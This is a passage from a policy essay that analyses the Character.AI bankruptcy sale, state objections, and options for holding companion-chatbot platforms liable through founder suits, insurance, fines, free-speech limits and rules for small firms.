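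By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale. In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the California Attorney General objected that the sale would auction private chats with no safeguards for consumers. Hong reports that the coalition also told the court the platform "cannot be transferred without the safeguards" that state companion-chatbot laws require. The data for sale included internal risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Those scores could help a litigator show which users the company believed were in danger and which personas they were talking to.

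Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* lists Immersive Holdings as the backup bidder and puts the deals' expected closing around the end of December. Excluding under-18s' accounts partly meets one of the states' demands. But the states believe that many minors' accounts carry adult birthdates, and those would transfer. Other conditions depend on the court's order.

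The cash offers total $44.7 million, using the $24.7 million cash figure from The News International. If the company's liabilities were $75 million, in the middle of its estimate, creditors would receive at most about 60 cents per dollar owed, before legal costs. The new owner is likely to take on some liabilities, which would reduce the shortfall. A family that won a new judgment over an old death would probably receive only a fraction of it.

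The sale could recreate the same problem. The buyer is a newly formed company, and the law normally protects its backer's other assets from the company's debts. If the company owns little beyond a platform worth about $32 million, an award much larger than that won't deter it either. The states could ask for a condition on the sale, such as a bond or an insurance policy that pays for future harm. Bankruptcy law lets state agencies continue to enforce safety and consumer laws during a bankruptcy case, although they usually can't collect money outside the court's process. An order to remove a category of personas may therefore be more useful than a penalty.

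### Founders, Google and insurers

A plaintiff can sue someone with more money than the platform. Kentucky is also suing Shazeer and his co-founder, Daniel De Freitas. The state alleges that both men personally coded much of the model and directed the company's conduct, and that they knew of the dangers because they had worked on LaMDA, the chatbot Google had declined to release. Company officers can be liable for wrongs they personally take part in, so the state has to prove that the two men did more than run the business.

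Google paid $2.7 billion in its 2024 licensing deal with Character.AI, at least 27 times the platform's estimated assets, so claims against Google or the founders would greatly raise min(F, A). But the founders had returned to Google by the time many of the violating personas that Futurism and others found were online. Suing them can influence how future founders design products, but it does little to influence a moderator's decision about a persona today.

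Making investors and model suppliers liable for every customer's mistakes may also lead them to deal only with large customers. It may be fairer to make them liable only when they knew about the problem or helped design the product.

Compulsory insurance would require a platform to hold a policy that covers damages it couldn't pay itself. Suppose a platform has a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing $200 million of harm. If it has $50 million in assets and no insurance, it expects to lose $1 million a year. A full policy would cost at least $4 million a year, so the platform would pay for all of the expected harm. If the insurer charged less for platforms that reviewed their popular personas, the platform would save money every month by reviewing them.

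An insurer can charge careful platforms less only if it can see how well they enforce their rules. Otherwise careful and careless companies pay the same premium, and insurance makes carelessness cheaper. Insurers could use removal audits to set premiums, but confidential settlements leave them with little data on the cost of claims. Policies usually exclude deliberate wrongs, so an insurer might refuse to pay if managers had knowingly kept up a persona that violated the rules.

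Fines imposed before harm occurs avoid many of these problems, because a regulator can keep each fine below the company's assets and impose it often. A $1 million fine with a 50% chance each year costs a platform $500,000 on average. A $500 million award with a 0.5% chance each year costs a company with $50 million in assets only $250,000 on average, half as much, because the company cannot pay more than it has. An early fine also comes while the platform can still change its conduct, which matters more to a child using it than compensation would.

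A regulator has to write rules that an inspector can check in advance, such as a deadline for reviewing reports or a review of each heavily used persona. Damages remain useful because a company might follow these rules and ignore a danger they left out.

### Free speech and small firms

Critics argue that liability would make platforms delete lawful fiction. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court reasoned that a bookseller who had to read everything would stock less. A platform with 100 million personas could react the same way, and strict liability for every reply would probably lead it to remove many horror, crime and romance characters.

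The objection is weaker against negligence, because a platform that reviews its most used personas doesn't need to fear liability for the rest. It's also weaker when a rule governs conduct rather than ideas. A law can bar personas from claiming to hold a medical licence, or require age checks, without limiting what adults write. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify users' ages. But a threat from a jealous boyfriend persona is harder to classify, since the same words could be manipulation in one chat and part of a scene the user asked for in another.

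Courts could avoid some of the difficulty by holding a platform to its own promises. A company that advertises a ban on violent extremism but leaves up personas of mass killers may be deceiving its customers. The company could respond by promising less and hosting the same personas without that legal risk. The law therefore also needs minimum rules that apply whatever a platform promises, at least for minors and for content that is already illegal.

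Small firms object instead that only large companies can afford lawyers, insurance and age checks. The maximum penalty for one day under New York's law is more than 12 years of revenue for Seewa, the one-man service that brings in about $100 a month. A percentage fine could be too small, since 10% of Seewa's annual revenue is about $120.

Some duties cost a company of any size very little. Nomi, with only seven employees, instructed every companion to refuse child sexual exploitation material, and a sole developer can remove the few personas that most users visit. Lawmakers can apply these duties to every platform and reserve audits and compulsory insurance for those above a certain number of users. Under a high threshold, the small, lax sites that some users move to would face the lightest rules, so the basic duties should cover the harms that matter most.

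Fines won't deter a developer who has almost no assets or lives in a country that won't enforce them. Britain's law deals with this by letting Ofcom ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers and internet providers to stop serving a site. That would cut off the platform's income and visitors even if a fine couldn't be collected, but a court has to agree, and users with VPNs could still reach the site.
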